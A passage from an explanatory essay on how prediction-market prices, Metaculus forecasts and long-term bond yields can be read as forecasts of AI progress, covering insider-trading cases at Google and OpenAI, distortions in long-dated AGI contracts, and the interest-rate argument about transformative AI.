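The study can't show whether real-money markets are better than platforms without real money, because Asterisk's list had too few matching questions to compare Kalshi and Polymarket with Metaculus, or with Manifold, where people bet play money. The author concludes that the exchanges may be more accurate than older forecasting methods but haven't been shown to be. On short-term questions with active trading, the evidence supports taking a price seriously as a starting point. Neither this study nor the election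 record shows that a price deserves more trust than a forecast from a well-scored platform.

### Insiders at Google and OpenAI

Most traders have only public information, and the price combines their readings of it. But someone who works at the company a market is about may already know the answer. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, with using such knowledge to trade on Polymarket.

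According to the Justice Department's press release, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, Spagnuolo used an internal Google tool with a banner reading "Google Confidential" in red. Between 15 October and 4 December 2025, he allegedly risked about $2.75 million, under the name AlphaRaccoon, on markets related to what he had seen there. His account made about $1.2 million in profit when Google published the information and the markets resolved. Prosecutors charged him with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. These are allegations, and in September his lawyers asked a federal judge to dismiss the case.

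Most of the bets were about Google's annual list of its most-searched people. Spagnuolo allegedly first bet on the rapper Kendrick Lamar to top the list, then placed new bets after Google's internal data showed the singer D4vd ahead (Associated Press, *Google employee charged with using confidential search data to make $1.2 million*, 2026). Prosecutors say most traders gave D4vd almost no chance at the time (KIOS, *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million*, 2026).

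Other people noticed AlphaRaccoon's bets before Google released the list. KIOS reports that Polymarket users on the chat service Discord look for large, unusual trades and encourage each other to copy them. One wrote that "AlphaRaccoon has alpha", meaning an edge over other traders, and another recommended checking the account before betting. Copying can carry an insider's information into the price faster than the insider could alone, but it can do the same with the mistakes of a rich gambler who only looks like an insider. Copied bets also fail the test of independence, so 20 of them don't represent 20 separate opinions.

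The profit suggests that the price didn't yet fully reflect the information when he traded. An insider who knows that a contract will pay a dollar makes 95 cents if he buys it at 5 cents, but only 5 cents if he buys it at 95. He therefore wants to buy as much as possible before others work out what he knows, so he has a reason to hide both his trades and his information.

OpenAI fired an employee for similar conduct. *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, on the technology site Slashdot, quotes a Wired report that Fidji Simo, the company's head of applications, told staff about the dismissal in an internal message early in 2026. She said the employee had used confidential OpenAI information "in connection with external prediction markets (e.g. Polymarket)". The Information also reported the dismissal. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the employee's name or the trades, so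 outsiders can't tell which prices the trades affected.

There may have been many more such trades. The same report describes an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company, that flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket accounts as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. These were bets on the release dates of products such as Sora and GPT-5, and on whether Sam Altman would keep his job as chief executive. Slashdot relays that in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 accounts with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome.

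The pattern is suspicious, but it isn't proof. One person can open 13 accounts, and rumours of a launch may have been circulating. The strength of the evidence also depends on how often groups of new accounts place large bets on a launch that doesn't happen. Unusual Whales flagged accounts partly for their trading history and the size of their bets, so it's hard to estimate a false-alarm rate from the flagged cases alone.

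### What the rules forbid

Kalshi and Polymarket once "actively courted" people with inside information, on the grounds that their bets supplied a signal, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. By May 2026, Polymarket had rewritten its rules to bar users from trading on a contract if they might hold confidential information about it or could influence the outcome, the Associated Press reports.

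Kalshi also investigates and punishes insiders. It caught a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast who had traded about $4,000, with "near-perfect" success, on markets about MrBeast's videos. Fortune (2026) reports that the exchange suspended the editor for two years, fined him $20,000 and alerted federal regulators, and that his employer fired him. Kalshi's head of enforcement told ABC News, in *'Survival is at stake'* (2026), that his team searches employment records and social media for links between suspicious bettors and events. The company opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and says it passed that number in the first quarter of 2026. The increase could mean more insider trading, closer monitoring or more customers.

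OpenAI's own policies prohibit employees from using its confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets, according to a spokesperson. Google called the alleged bets a serious breach of its policies and put Spagnuolo on leave. But a Google spokesperson told the Associated Press that the tool he used was available to all employees, so a very large number of people could have seen the same data.

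US federal law is less settled. The main theory in these cases is misappropriation, which means trading on information in breach of a duty to whoever entrusted it to you. Knowing more than other traders isn't a crime under this theory, so a person who works out a release date from public clues can bet on it. Prosecutors first applied the theory to prediction markets in the case of Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US soldier whom they accuse of making more than $400,000 on Polymarket by betting on the capture of Venezuela's president. The law firm Debevoise thinks prosecutors could use it against anyone who trades on confidential corporate information in breach of a duty (*DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge*, 2026). That would include staff at AI developers, even those who live outside the United States.

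On 26 October 2026, a federal court refused to dismiss the charges against Van Dyke. According to Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026), the court read the Commodity Exchange Act as covering insider trading by misappropriation. But the commodities-fraud charge also requires his contracts to be "swaps", which under the Act must be connected with a potential financial, economic or commercial consequence. Steptoe's *Are Geopolitical Event Contracts "Swaps"?* (2026) notes that the judge left the question of whether they are swaps for the trial, which was due to start on 7 December.

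Spagnuolo's lawyers make the same argument. They say that a bet on who will top Google's list isn't a financial instrument, and that a law read broadly enough to cover it would also cover a charity raffle, according to TecnoAndroid's *Polymarket, la difesa dell'ingegnere Google*. They also argue that US courts have no jurisdiction over trades he made from Zurich. The release of an AI model has more obvious commercial consequences than a list of celebrities, so these defences would probably be harder to use for trades about OpenAI's products. Even if the defences succeeded, exchanges could still ban the traders and employers could still fire them.

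### Whether insiders make prices better

Insider trading can look good to someone who only wants a forecast. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* that it "should only increase accuracy", because it is bad for other traders but good for people seeking information. If an OpenAI employee knows that a model will come out on Thursday and buys until the contract costs 90 cents, readers learn something they could not have learned from public information, while the people who sold to her lose money.

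The main reply is that those people will stop trading. A column in Semafor argues that insiders drive away both ordinary users and market-makers, the firms that continually offer to buy and sell so that others can trade when they want to. The president of Citadel Securities, one of the largest market-makers, told the columnist that his firm was interested in prediction markets. The columnist thinks the firm won't take part if it expects to trade against insiders.

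Suppose a contract pays a dollar if an AI model is released, and public information puts the chance of release at 50%. A market-maker offers to buy contracts at 48 cents and sell them at 52, so it expects to make 2 cents on each trade with an uninformed person. If an insider who knows the release is coming buys at 52 cents, the market-maker loses 48 cents. It loses the same amount if an insider who knows the release isn't coming sells to it at 48. If more than 4% of its trades are with insiders, it loses money overall.

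The market-maker can protect itself by widening the gap between its prices. If 20% of its trades are with insiders, it has to buy at 40 cents and sell at 60 just to break even. A careful outsider who has studied the company and puts the chance at 57% can't profit at those prices, so she doesn't trade and the price doesn't reflect her research. The price may then become very accurate in the last two days, when insiders trade, but less accurate in the preceding months, when insiders know nothing and outsiders have left, which would leave someone planning a year ahead worse off.

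It is unclear how large this effect is on Kalshi or Polymarket. Both have grown enormously despite the scandals, and people who enjoy betting may not care much about losing to insiders. Semafor also concedes that the exchanges benefit from accurate odds, because television channels would stop showing odds that were often wrong, and that insiders help make the odds accurate. So Alexander is probably right about the days just before an announcement, but his "only" is too strong.

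Another reply is that insiders can change what happens. An engineer who has bet that a model will come out by Friday has a reason to rush a safety test, and one who has bet against it has a reason to find a problem. In either case, the price could turn out to be right because the engineer influenced the release date, so it would be a poor guide to how fast the technology was advancing. Exchanges address this risk by banning trading by people who can influence an outcome as well as by people who already know it, although these are often the same people.

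### AI questions on which insiders could trade

Inside knowledge is most likely to reach a price when someone has already decided the answer, the public will learn it soon, and the market is liquid enough to make a bet profitable. Release dates meet all three conditions. A company chooses the date, and engineers, marketing staff and outside partners may know it weeks in advance. The suspicious accounts that bet on OpenAI's products fit this pattern, and so does a new account that bet on Altman's return in November 2023, two days after his removal. It made over $16,000 and never traded again.

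Prices in markets on leaderboard rankings reflect less inside knowledge, because no single company controls the rankings. Asterisk found a few dozen markets, with a combined volume of $25 million, on which developer would have the top AI model on a given date. Some of Kalshi's markets use Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. Staff at a developer may know that a strong model is coming before the deadline and how it did in internal tests, but they don't know what their rivals are about to release or how people will vote. A Google employee could be right about Google's next model and still lose her bet because Anthropic released a better one just before the deadline. A rise in a company's price may be evidence of an imminent release, but it is weaker evidence that the company will rank first.

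Asterisk says these markets are not good enough to help anyone choose a supplier or a policy, partly because AI experts don't consider Arena a credible measure of quality. That is a criticism of the question being traded on, and traders may still predict the Arena ranking well. A reader who cares about the ranking itself can use the price.

In a market on a release date, a sudden jump from 30 to 80 cents shortly before the deadline deserves attention unless a public rumour explains it. A price that stays low is harder to interpret. If insiders nearly always traded before a launch, the absence of such trading would be good evidence that no launch was coming. But employees now risk their jobs and possibly prison if they trade, so more of them will presumably stay away. A quiet market a week before the deadline is therefore weaker evidence against a launch than it would have been in 2023.

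Suppose an exchange offered a contract on whether OpenAI would *announce* AGI by the end of next year. Senior staff might know of plans for an announcement, and some of them could decide whether to make it, so the price could reflect inside knowledge about the company's publicity. It would be much weaker evidence of whether the system met anyone else's definition of AGI. For a contract on whether AI will be able to do most people's jobs by 2035, no employee knows the answer, and insiders can contribute at most a better-informed guess.

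## Why market prices are weaker guides to distant AI dates

Someone with a well-informed guess about AI in 2035 may choose not to bet on it. Unlike a bet on next month's model release, the bet would tie up her money for years, and by then a payout may be worth less to her, or nothing. The AGI contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket are also mostly about what companies will say.

### Money that traders can't use elsewhere

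Suppose a contract pays a dollar if AGI arrives within seven years, and a trader puts the chance at 50%. If the contract settled tomorrow, she would pay up to 50 cents for it. But at 4% interest, 38 cents in the bank grows to 50 cents over seven years, so she buys "yes" only below 38 cents. The same limit applies to "no", which costs less than 38 cents only when "yes" costs more than 62. When "yes" costs between 38 and 62 cents, she leaves her money in the bank. If the contract settled in one year, she would do so only when "yes" cost between 48 and 52 cents.

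The range is centred on her credence only if that credence is 50%. If she thought AGI was 10% likely, she would buy "yes" if it cost less than about 8 cents, and "no" if "yes" cost more than about 32 cents. So she wouldn't trade at 30 cents, even though she would think that price three times too high.

People who disagree strongly enough will still trade. The buyers of one "yes" contract and one "no" contract together lock up a dollar, which would have earned 32 cents in the bank over the seven years. Both can expect to beat the bank only if the probabilities they assign differ by more than 32 percentage points. Someone who puts the probability at 70% will trade with someone who puts it at 10%, but no price would suit both a person at 40% and a person at 60%.

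A trader can also sell before the contract settles. That shortens the wait, but her profit then depends on what other traders will pay when she sells. She might buy a contract she considers overpriced because she expects excitement about the next big model to raise the price further.

In 2012, Antweiler modelled how tied-up money distorts prices. Maresca explains that the distortion arises because the two sides of a bet cost different amounts. At a price of 20 cents, a "yes" bettor ties up 20 cents and a "no" bettor ties up 80. A 2-cent error in the price then offers the "yes" bettor a return of 11.1% but the "no" bettor only 2.5%. More people therefore find it worthwhile to push a low price up than down, and the reverse is true of high prices. This pulls prices towards 50%, more so the longer bettors must wait for the outcome, so unlikely events look more likely than they are and likely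 events look less likely.

Page and Clemen found this pattern in 2013, in more than 500,000 trades from 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade. Prices were reasonably well calibrated near settlement, but in markets with more than 100 days to go, prices of 20 and 80 cents were off by 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points. But this doesn't give readers a formula for correcting the price of a market that settles in seven years. When Maresca extended Page and Clemen's fitted curve to two years, it produced implausible errors of more than 30 points for events with a true chance of 5% or 95%.

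Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024, and Polymarket followed in September 2025. When Maresca wrote in February 2026, no market lasting more than a year and a half had settled under these policies, so Maresca instead simulated 400 markets, each with ten traders run by the language model GPT-5.2. Every trader had $10,000 and a private sample of 200 random draws for estimating the event's true probability, which was always 5% or 95%. The event was either four days or two years away. Outside the market, traders could earn 4% a year safely or an expected 10% in a risky asset. Half the markets also paid 4% on positions.

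The two-year wait added a bias of only 0.72 percentage points, compared with about 6 points in an extended version of Antweiler's model. The wait affected participation much more. Traders put 75% of their wealth into the four-day markets and 17% into the two-year ones. Interest raised the two-year share to 62% and removed about 83% of the loss in accuracy.

The result is good evidence that interest brings money back into slow markets, but much weaker evidence that a real AGI price is off by less than a point. Maresca cites research in which markets of language models priced assets close to their true value, with smaller bubbles than human traders produce. The simulation also left out cautious traders because they rarely bet in trial runs. And 200 draws are enough to estimate a 5% chance to within about 1.5 points, but nobody can take such draws from the future of AI.

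In early 2026, Kalshi paid 3.25% interest on positions and Polymarket paid 4%, which makes up for what a trader could earn in a savings account but not in shares. A trader who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within seven years, and who could earn 10% a year in shares, would still have no reason to trade a seven-year Kalshi contract priced between roughly 32 and 68 cents. People who expect AGI soon are the natural buyers of "yes", but they may hope to earn much more than 10% from AI companies' shares, so they give up the most by buying it. The exchanges also pay interest on a position's current value, so if someone buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and the price halves, she earns interest on $250 rather than the $500 she spent, even if she later turns out to be right.

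### What a dollar is worth after AGI

Interest makes up for waiting, but AGI might also change how much money matters. If it made everyone rich, an extra dollar would be worth less to a trader than it is today. Let k be the value of a dollar after AGI as a fraction of its value otherwise, and ignore the wait for now. A trader who gives AGI probability p and buys "yes" at price c gains 1 − c dollars if AGI arrives and loses c dollars if it doesn't. She breaks even when

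p × k × (1 − c) = (1 − p) × c

which gives

c = pk / (pk + 1 − p)

If p and k are both 0.5, the price is 33 cents. "No" breaks even at the same price, so if all traders think this way, the market will settle at 33 cents even though each gives AGI a 50% chance.

| Traders' credence in AGI | Price if k = 2 | Price if k = 1 | Price if k = 0.5 | Price if k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33¢ | 20¢ | 11¢ | 2¢ |
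| 50% | 67¢ | 50¢ | 33¢ | 9¢ |
| 80% | 89¢ | 80¢ | 67¢ | 29¢ |

The first column shows prices for people who would value money more after AGI. A translator who expects AI to take her job, for example, might buy "yes" as insurance and pay more than the odds justify. So the distortion can go in either direction, and a reader can't work out k from the price. A price of 33 cents appears twice in the table, once for traders who put the probability at 20% and once for traders who put it at 50%.

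Catastrophe is the extreme case, with k near zero. A trader who is sure that AGI would kill everyone gains nothing by buying "yes", even if she is 99% sure that it is coming. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Prediction Markets* makes this point and suggests that markets may therefore work less well for AI timelines than for other questions. The size of the effect depends on how many traders are that pessimistic. If traders think AGI has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe and would otherwise leave the value of money unchanged, k averages 0.8, and a 50% credence gives a price of 44 cents. For a contract on human extinction itself, the price would be close to zero however likely traders thought extinction was.

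People who believe money will matter less after AGI should also be less willing to save, so economists look for signs of that belief in real interest rates, as Roytburg (2026) notes in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

### Contracts that pay out on an announcement

For the AGI contracts that people can buy, k is probably close to 1, because a public statement is enough to settle them. If a company announces AGI, the winners can spend their money the next day in much the same economy as before.

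The broadest of these contracts is on Kalshi. *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a page on the site of the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare, gives its rules. The contract pays out if any company officially and explicitly announces that it has achieved or developed AGI. Phrases such as "near-AGI" don't count. The company can be private if at least two of the listed business news sources have covered its finances or profile. The rules don't define AGI or name a test a system must pass.

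A second Kalshi contract, on Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, pays out if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, and OpenAI is the only source for settling it. Polymarket's 2025 contract also accepted a statement from an official OpenAI representative or "a consensus of credible reporting", according to Struct's trading data page *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* lists the prices for the contract's successor.

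| Exchange | Event | Price of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Any company announces AGI | June 2026: 64¢ for before 2029, 71¢ for before 2030, 73¢ for before 2031 |
| Kalshi | OpenAI announces AGI | April 2026: 15¢ for before 2027, 26¢ for before 2028, 44¢ for before 2030 |
| Polymarket | OpenAI announces AGI in 2025 | Ended at 0.1¢ |
| Polymarket | OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | May 2026: about 11¢ |

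On Manifold, users write their own questions and bet a virtual currency that they can donate to charity but not withdraw. In January 2024, AI Impacts knew of two Manifold markets on the year human-level AI will arrive, both with few bettors. At the time, forecasts on the markets and platforms it followed ranged from 2031 to 2038.

A price of 71 cents for an announcement of AGI before 2030 doesn't mean a 71% chance of AGI by then. Suppose that if AGI exists by 2030, there is a 95% chance that some company will have announced it. If there is also a 35% chance that a company claims AGI when it doesn't exist, the price fits a 60% chance of AGI. If the chance of a false claim is instead 68%, the price fits a 10% chance of AGI just as well. That higher figure isn't absurd, because there are many AI companies, a claim of AGI attracts investors, and the contract pays out if even one company makes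 the claim.

The three prices for that contract also look odd together. They imply a 7% chance that the first announcement comes in 2029 and only a 2% chance that it comes in 2030. If no company has announced AGI by the end of 2029, the chance of an announcement in 2030 is therefore 2 in 29, or about 7%, compared with 19% for 2029 if none has come before then. Traders might have a reason for this, such as thinking that companies that have waited that long have given up on using the term. But the same pattern would also appear if few people bother to correct the price of the longest-dated contract.

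Public statements in 2026 show that it can be hard to decide whether a company has announced AGI. In March, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI." Jacobs (2026), in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*, reports that Fridman had defined AGI as a system that could start and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company had to last, and he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. Kalshi's contract was still open in June. "We" could mean the whole industry, and a remark on a podcast is hardly an official announcement. Huang declared AGI again in September, and he has a financial interest in the claim, as TechSpot pointed out in its headline, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again,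 and again he's selling GPUs*.

Greg Brockman's remarks at the launch of Astra in September are a harder case. The OpenAI president said "Welcome to the AGI era" without naming a system that has achieved AGI. But when reporters asked him about it, he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026). A company's president is surely an official representative, so holders of "yes" on a contract with Polymarket's wording could argue that they had won. Holders of "no" could reply that "for me personally" means he wasn't speaking for OpenAI.

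*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes how the exchanges settle such arguments. At Kalshi, employees check the sources named in the rules and pass unclear cases to a committee. Polymarket uses a system called UMA, in which someone proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit. The outcome stands unless somebody challenges it within a set period, which ranges from two hours to two days. Only about 1.5% of proposals are challenged, and holders of UMA's cryptocurrency decide most of the serious disputes by vote.

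These rulings can go against traders who predicted the event correctly. a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail*, by a venture-capital investor in the industry, describes a market where people bet over $200 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit. The market first settled as "yes", after the BBC and others had called his outfit a suit, then flipped to "no" when token holders disputed the result. Other traders correctly predicted that a US government shutdown would end on 12 November, but lost because the official website named in the rules wasn't updated until the 13th. When traders expect problems like these, the price partly reflects their guesses about the ruling. Whether an announced system counts as AGI seems at least as open to argument as whether an outfit counts as a suit.

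The chance of an announcement can also change without any change in how soon AI will be able to do most people's work. Until April 2026, OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft were due to end once OpenAI was judged to have reached AGI. The two companies then agreed that the payments would run through 2030 regardless of technical progress. This removed a financial reason for OpenAI to declare AGI and a reason for Microsoft to dispute the declaration, so it could have made an announcement more or less likely.

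### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus's two main AGI questions list tests that a single system has to pass, rather than relying on a company's claim. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* sets out the conditions, and the medians below come from the site's question list.

| | "Weakly general" AI | "First general" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver award | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
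| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to; a 75th-percentile score in SAT mathematics, with fewer than ten SAT papers in the training data | At least 75% in every subject of a large question set, and 90% on average |
| Other skills | Exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Solving 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt; assembling a model Ferrari from instructions |
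| Median, July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

A system could meet every condition in the first column and still be useless to any employer. The conditions in the second column are harder, but the longest tasks are holding a two-hour conversation and assembling a model kit, and one successful demonstration is enough for either. Most jobs require people to do adequate work for months, remember what they were told months earlier, and notice their own mistakes.

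The question on weakly general AI also shows how an odd condition can determine the forecast date. When *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* appeared, Metaculus users expected such a system in April 2026. By July 2026, the median forecast was still more than two years away, although AI had improved enormously. One reason may be that the question limits how many SAT papers can be in the system's training data. A developer would have to leave out nearly all of them, and it is hard to see who would pay for that.

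The medians were then 57 months apart, but users answering a third question expected a gap of only 26 months. A commenter on the post explained the difference by pointing out that the median gap needn't equal the gap between the medians. Suppose a forecaster considers three futures equally likely, in which weak AGI arrives in 2027, 2029 or 2035 and general AI follows six years, one year and one year later, respectively. Her medians are 2029 and 2033, four years apart, yet her median gap is one year. Subtracting one Metaculus date from another can therefore give a gap that no forecaster expects. Different people may also have answered each question, and some forecasts were probably out of date. Another commenter suspected that traders had missed an easy profit, but there are no trades on Metaculus.

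### Thin markets and people with a stake

AGI contracts attract little money. Polymarket's 2025 contract drew $358,000 from about 1,000 traders, averaging roughly $68 per transaction. Over one stretch in May 2026, individual trades in its successor ranged from about $2 to $50. By comparison, a market on how often Elon Musk would tweet in one week had attracted $686,000, according to Astral Codex Ten.

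Some shorter-term AI questions attract much more trading. Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI* that bets on a new OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million. A Kalshi contract on which company will have the best AI at the end of 2026, as judged by the Arena ranking, had passed $8.7 million by mid-August, according to Lance's *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026). But not every near-term question is heavily traded. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* had only about $319,000 in trading, spread over several valuation ranges.

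It takes little money to move the price in a thin market. If sellers are offering 5,000 "yes" contracts at 11 to 20 cents, with an average of 15 cents, a buyer with $750 can nearly double the quoted probability of AGI. A founder raising money or a campaigner for tighter regulation might like a headline saying that traders expect AGI sooner, while someone betting against AI shares would want the opposite. It is unknown whether anyone has tried this with an AGI contract.

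Other traders normally undo such a push because doing so is profitable, but a distant settlement date weakens their incentive. Suppose a manipulator raises a seven-year contract from 30 to 40 cents. A trader who still believes in 30% can buy "no" for 60 cents and expects to get back 70. Over seven years, that is a return of about 2.2% a year, less than the bank pays. If the exchange adds 4% interest, correcting the price becomes worthwhile again, so interest payments also give some protection against manipulation.

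Kalshi's rules for the any-company contract ban trading by anyone with material non-public information, which should exclude the executives who could make the announcement. The rules also ban trading by employees of the news organisations that help settle the contract. That leaves a small group of outsiders, and their trades don't show whether they understand AI or just enjoy betting on it.

Some of the traders are now AI systems. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, relays a founder's claim that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Automated traders could improve prices in thinly traded markets, since they can profitably look for mistakes worth only a few dollars. But they may make the same mistakes as one another. Kota gave three language models the same search results and had them decide how 1,189 past Kalshi questions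 had turned out. The correlations between their errors were moderate to high, from 0.53 to 0.69. Judging past events isn't the same as forecasting, but the result gives some reason not to treat AI traders' forecasts as independent.

### What better criteria could repair

An exchange could write an AGI contract whose price depended on a system's ability rather than on publicity, such as a chief executive's enthusiasm on a podcast. Independent testers might draw a random sample of occupations and give the system several weeks of real work in each. The contract would pay out "yes" if the system matched professionals in most of them.

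Automation is unlikely to remove the need for someone to judge borderline results. In Kota's experiment, the models got fewer than 67% of the questions about companies right, even though the outcomes were already known. Kota recommends leaving questions to people whenever the models' answers conflict or are uncertain.

Criteria that better match what people mean by AGI would also make the payoff distortion worse, so readers could less safely treat the contract's price as a probability. A contract that pays out on an announcement can do so while the economy is still normal, but one that pays out only when AI can do most jobs would do so in a world where k may be far from 1.

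Two people can avoid part of this problem by reversing the order of payment. The one who doubts that AGI will arrive by an agreed date pays the believer today, and the believer repays a larger sum if it hasn't arrived by then. The believer can then spend the money even if she expects a catastrophe. But the doubter has to trust her to repay years later, and an exchange that required the full repayment as a deposit would tie up the believer's money again.

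Contracts on nearer milestones are more practical. For example, an exchange could ask whether an AI system will complete a specified set of month-long engineering projects by the end of next year. Traders would get their money back soon, in a world where they could still use it, and interest would matter little. Readers would have to judge how much such projects reveal about AGI, but the price would at least be a forecast of something AI systems can do. Exchanges may not write such contracts, however. Astral Codex Ten observes that many of the important questions are long-term, conditional or hard to settle. It adds that all of these problems may have solutions, but exchanges have little reason to work on them while sports betting is making them so much money.

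## Bond yields, share prices and investment as forecasts of AI

Government bonds avoid several of the problems with AGI contracts. Nobody has to decide whether a company has announced AGI, and an investor can profit as soon as others adopt her view, without waiting for the technology. The market is also very large, with private investors holding about $17 trillion of US government bonds (Treasuries) at the start of 2023. Some pay out up to 30 years after they are issued, so their prices depend partly on what investors expect the economy to be like by then.

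A bond's yield is the yearly return from buying it today and holding it until it matures. When the price falls, the yield rises, because the buyer pays less for the same payments. Some Treasuries make payments that rise with inflation, and their yield is a real interest rate, meaning the return after inflation.

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that long-term real interest rates would be much higher if investors expected transformative AI soon. They use "transformative AI" to mean AI that changes the economy as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, which is a more demanding milestone than AGI under most definitions.

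### Why expecting transformative AI should raise interest rates

People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and people who expect to be dead have none. When fewer people save, borrowers have to offer more interest. Economists express this in a formula called the Ramsey rule. With the risk of extinction as a separate term, it is:

r = ρ + h + σ × g

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how strongly people prefer spending now to spending later, h is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate, and σ is how much people dislike being poor at one time and rich at another. The higher σ is, the more interest people must be offered before they save for a future in which they will be rich anyway.

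Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and σ at 1. With 2% growth and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%. A 10% yearly chance of extinction with 2% growth would make it 13%. Faster growth and extinction risk would both raise the rate, but the actual US 30-year real rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022.

Investors can't be certain about any of this, so the post also calculates how various timelines would affect the 30-year rate. In this model, transformative AI has a 15% chance of causing extinction and otherwise raises growth to 30%.

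| Probability of transformative AI | Predicted rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | About 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

Chow and colleagues concluded that investors thought transformative AI was very unlikely within ten years and unlikely within 30 to 50. The academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), makes the same prediction about rates. Halperin still held this view in March 2026, when the 30-year real rate had reached 2.75%. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), he called that the highest rate in 20 to 25 years, but far below what it would be if investors shared the beliefs common in San Francisco. He also said it would be hard to tell from interest rates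 whether investors expected 5% growth or the usual 2% or 3%.

The last two rows of the table depend on the model's assumption that the yearly probability is constant, so that a 50% chance by 2032 grows to almost 90% by the time a 30-year bond pays out. An investor might instead see a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 but think that if it hasn't arrived by then, present methods have failed and it won't arrive for decades. A single payment due in 30 years has a 50% chance of being nearly worthless to her, so she would pay half the usual price, which adds only about 2.4 percentage points to the yield. Low rates are therefore strong evidence that most investors aren't confident of transformative AI within 30 years, but weaker evidence that they put the chance within ten years below 50%.

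### Whether investors have considered the question

A market price can't reflect a forecast that no investor has made. One commenter on the post argued that almost no traders have a probability of transformative AI in mind, and that the few who do control too little money to affect prices. Another thought that some investors had estimates for the next five or ten years but almost none had one for the next 30.

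Chow and colleagues reply that ignoring the question would be very expensive. If rates should be three percentage points higher, Treasuries are overvalued by about 12%, or $2 trillion, and roughly half of that is in bonds with more than ten years to run. The objection has also weakened since 2023, because investors now hear about AI constantly. But they can hear about AI companies' profits without working out what 30% growth would do to a 30-year bond.

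The commenters also argued about whether investors were slow to react to COVID-19. US shares began to crash on 20 February 2020, and one commenter said that people she knew had been preparing for weeks. Others replied that 21 February was the first day that at least three countries outside China each reported ten or more new cases, so investors had reacted about as fast as the evidence came in. Even if investors were slow, they were only a few weeks late, whereas the AI argument requires them to overlook something for years, although that something has also never happened before.

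Investors may also agree with the argument and still not bet on it. They can bet on higher rates by short-selling long-term bonds, which means borrowing the bonds, selling them and buying them back later, more cheaply if rates have risen. One fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds would lose about 60% of its value if rates rose by three percentage points. But the wait could last years, as with the long-dated AGI contracts, and an investor may run out of money if rates fall first. If a catastrophe came without warning, rates would not rise in time for the investor to profit. A commenter familiar with the trading firm Jane Street said it doesn't make interest-rate bets that might take several years to pay off.

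People who expect extinction soon can also act on that view by borrowing, which can benefit them even if market prices never move to reflect it. Someone who gives humanity a 50% chance of extinction next year should borrow at any rate below 100%, because she sees an even chance of never having to repay. In practice, hardly anyone can borrow for decades at close to the government's rate without putting up collateral, so people with short timelines can't do much to raise rates this way.

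A third objection is that most people might gain little from AI and so would go on saving as before. Chow and colleagues answer that investors influence prices in proportion to their wealth, so a small group that expected to become extremely rich would still push interest rates up. They also doubt that the economy could grow by 30% a year without most people benefiting.

The first answer assumes that the people who get rich set the price of safe bonds. A 2026 paper by Maresca drops that assumption. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI in his model raises growth from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The gains go to people who own risky assets, while those who rely on safe bonds may end up worse off and so have more reason to save. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI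 Expectations* (2025), found that rates would rise when households compete for wealth before AI arrives, because wealth determines who will control the automated labour. The rich gain most in both models, so inequality alone doesn't determine whether rates rise or fall.

### Bond yields when developers release new models

Interest rates depend on many things besides AI, such as inflation and central banks, so a change in rates just after news about AI might be easier to interpret than their level. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, therefore studied 17 dates in 2023 and 2024 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek released a major model. They compared yields 15 trading days before each release with yields 15 trading days after it. They started that early because outsiders sometimes test a model before the public can use it.

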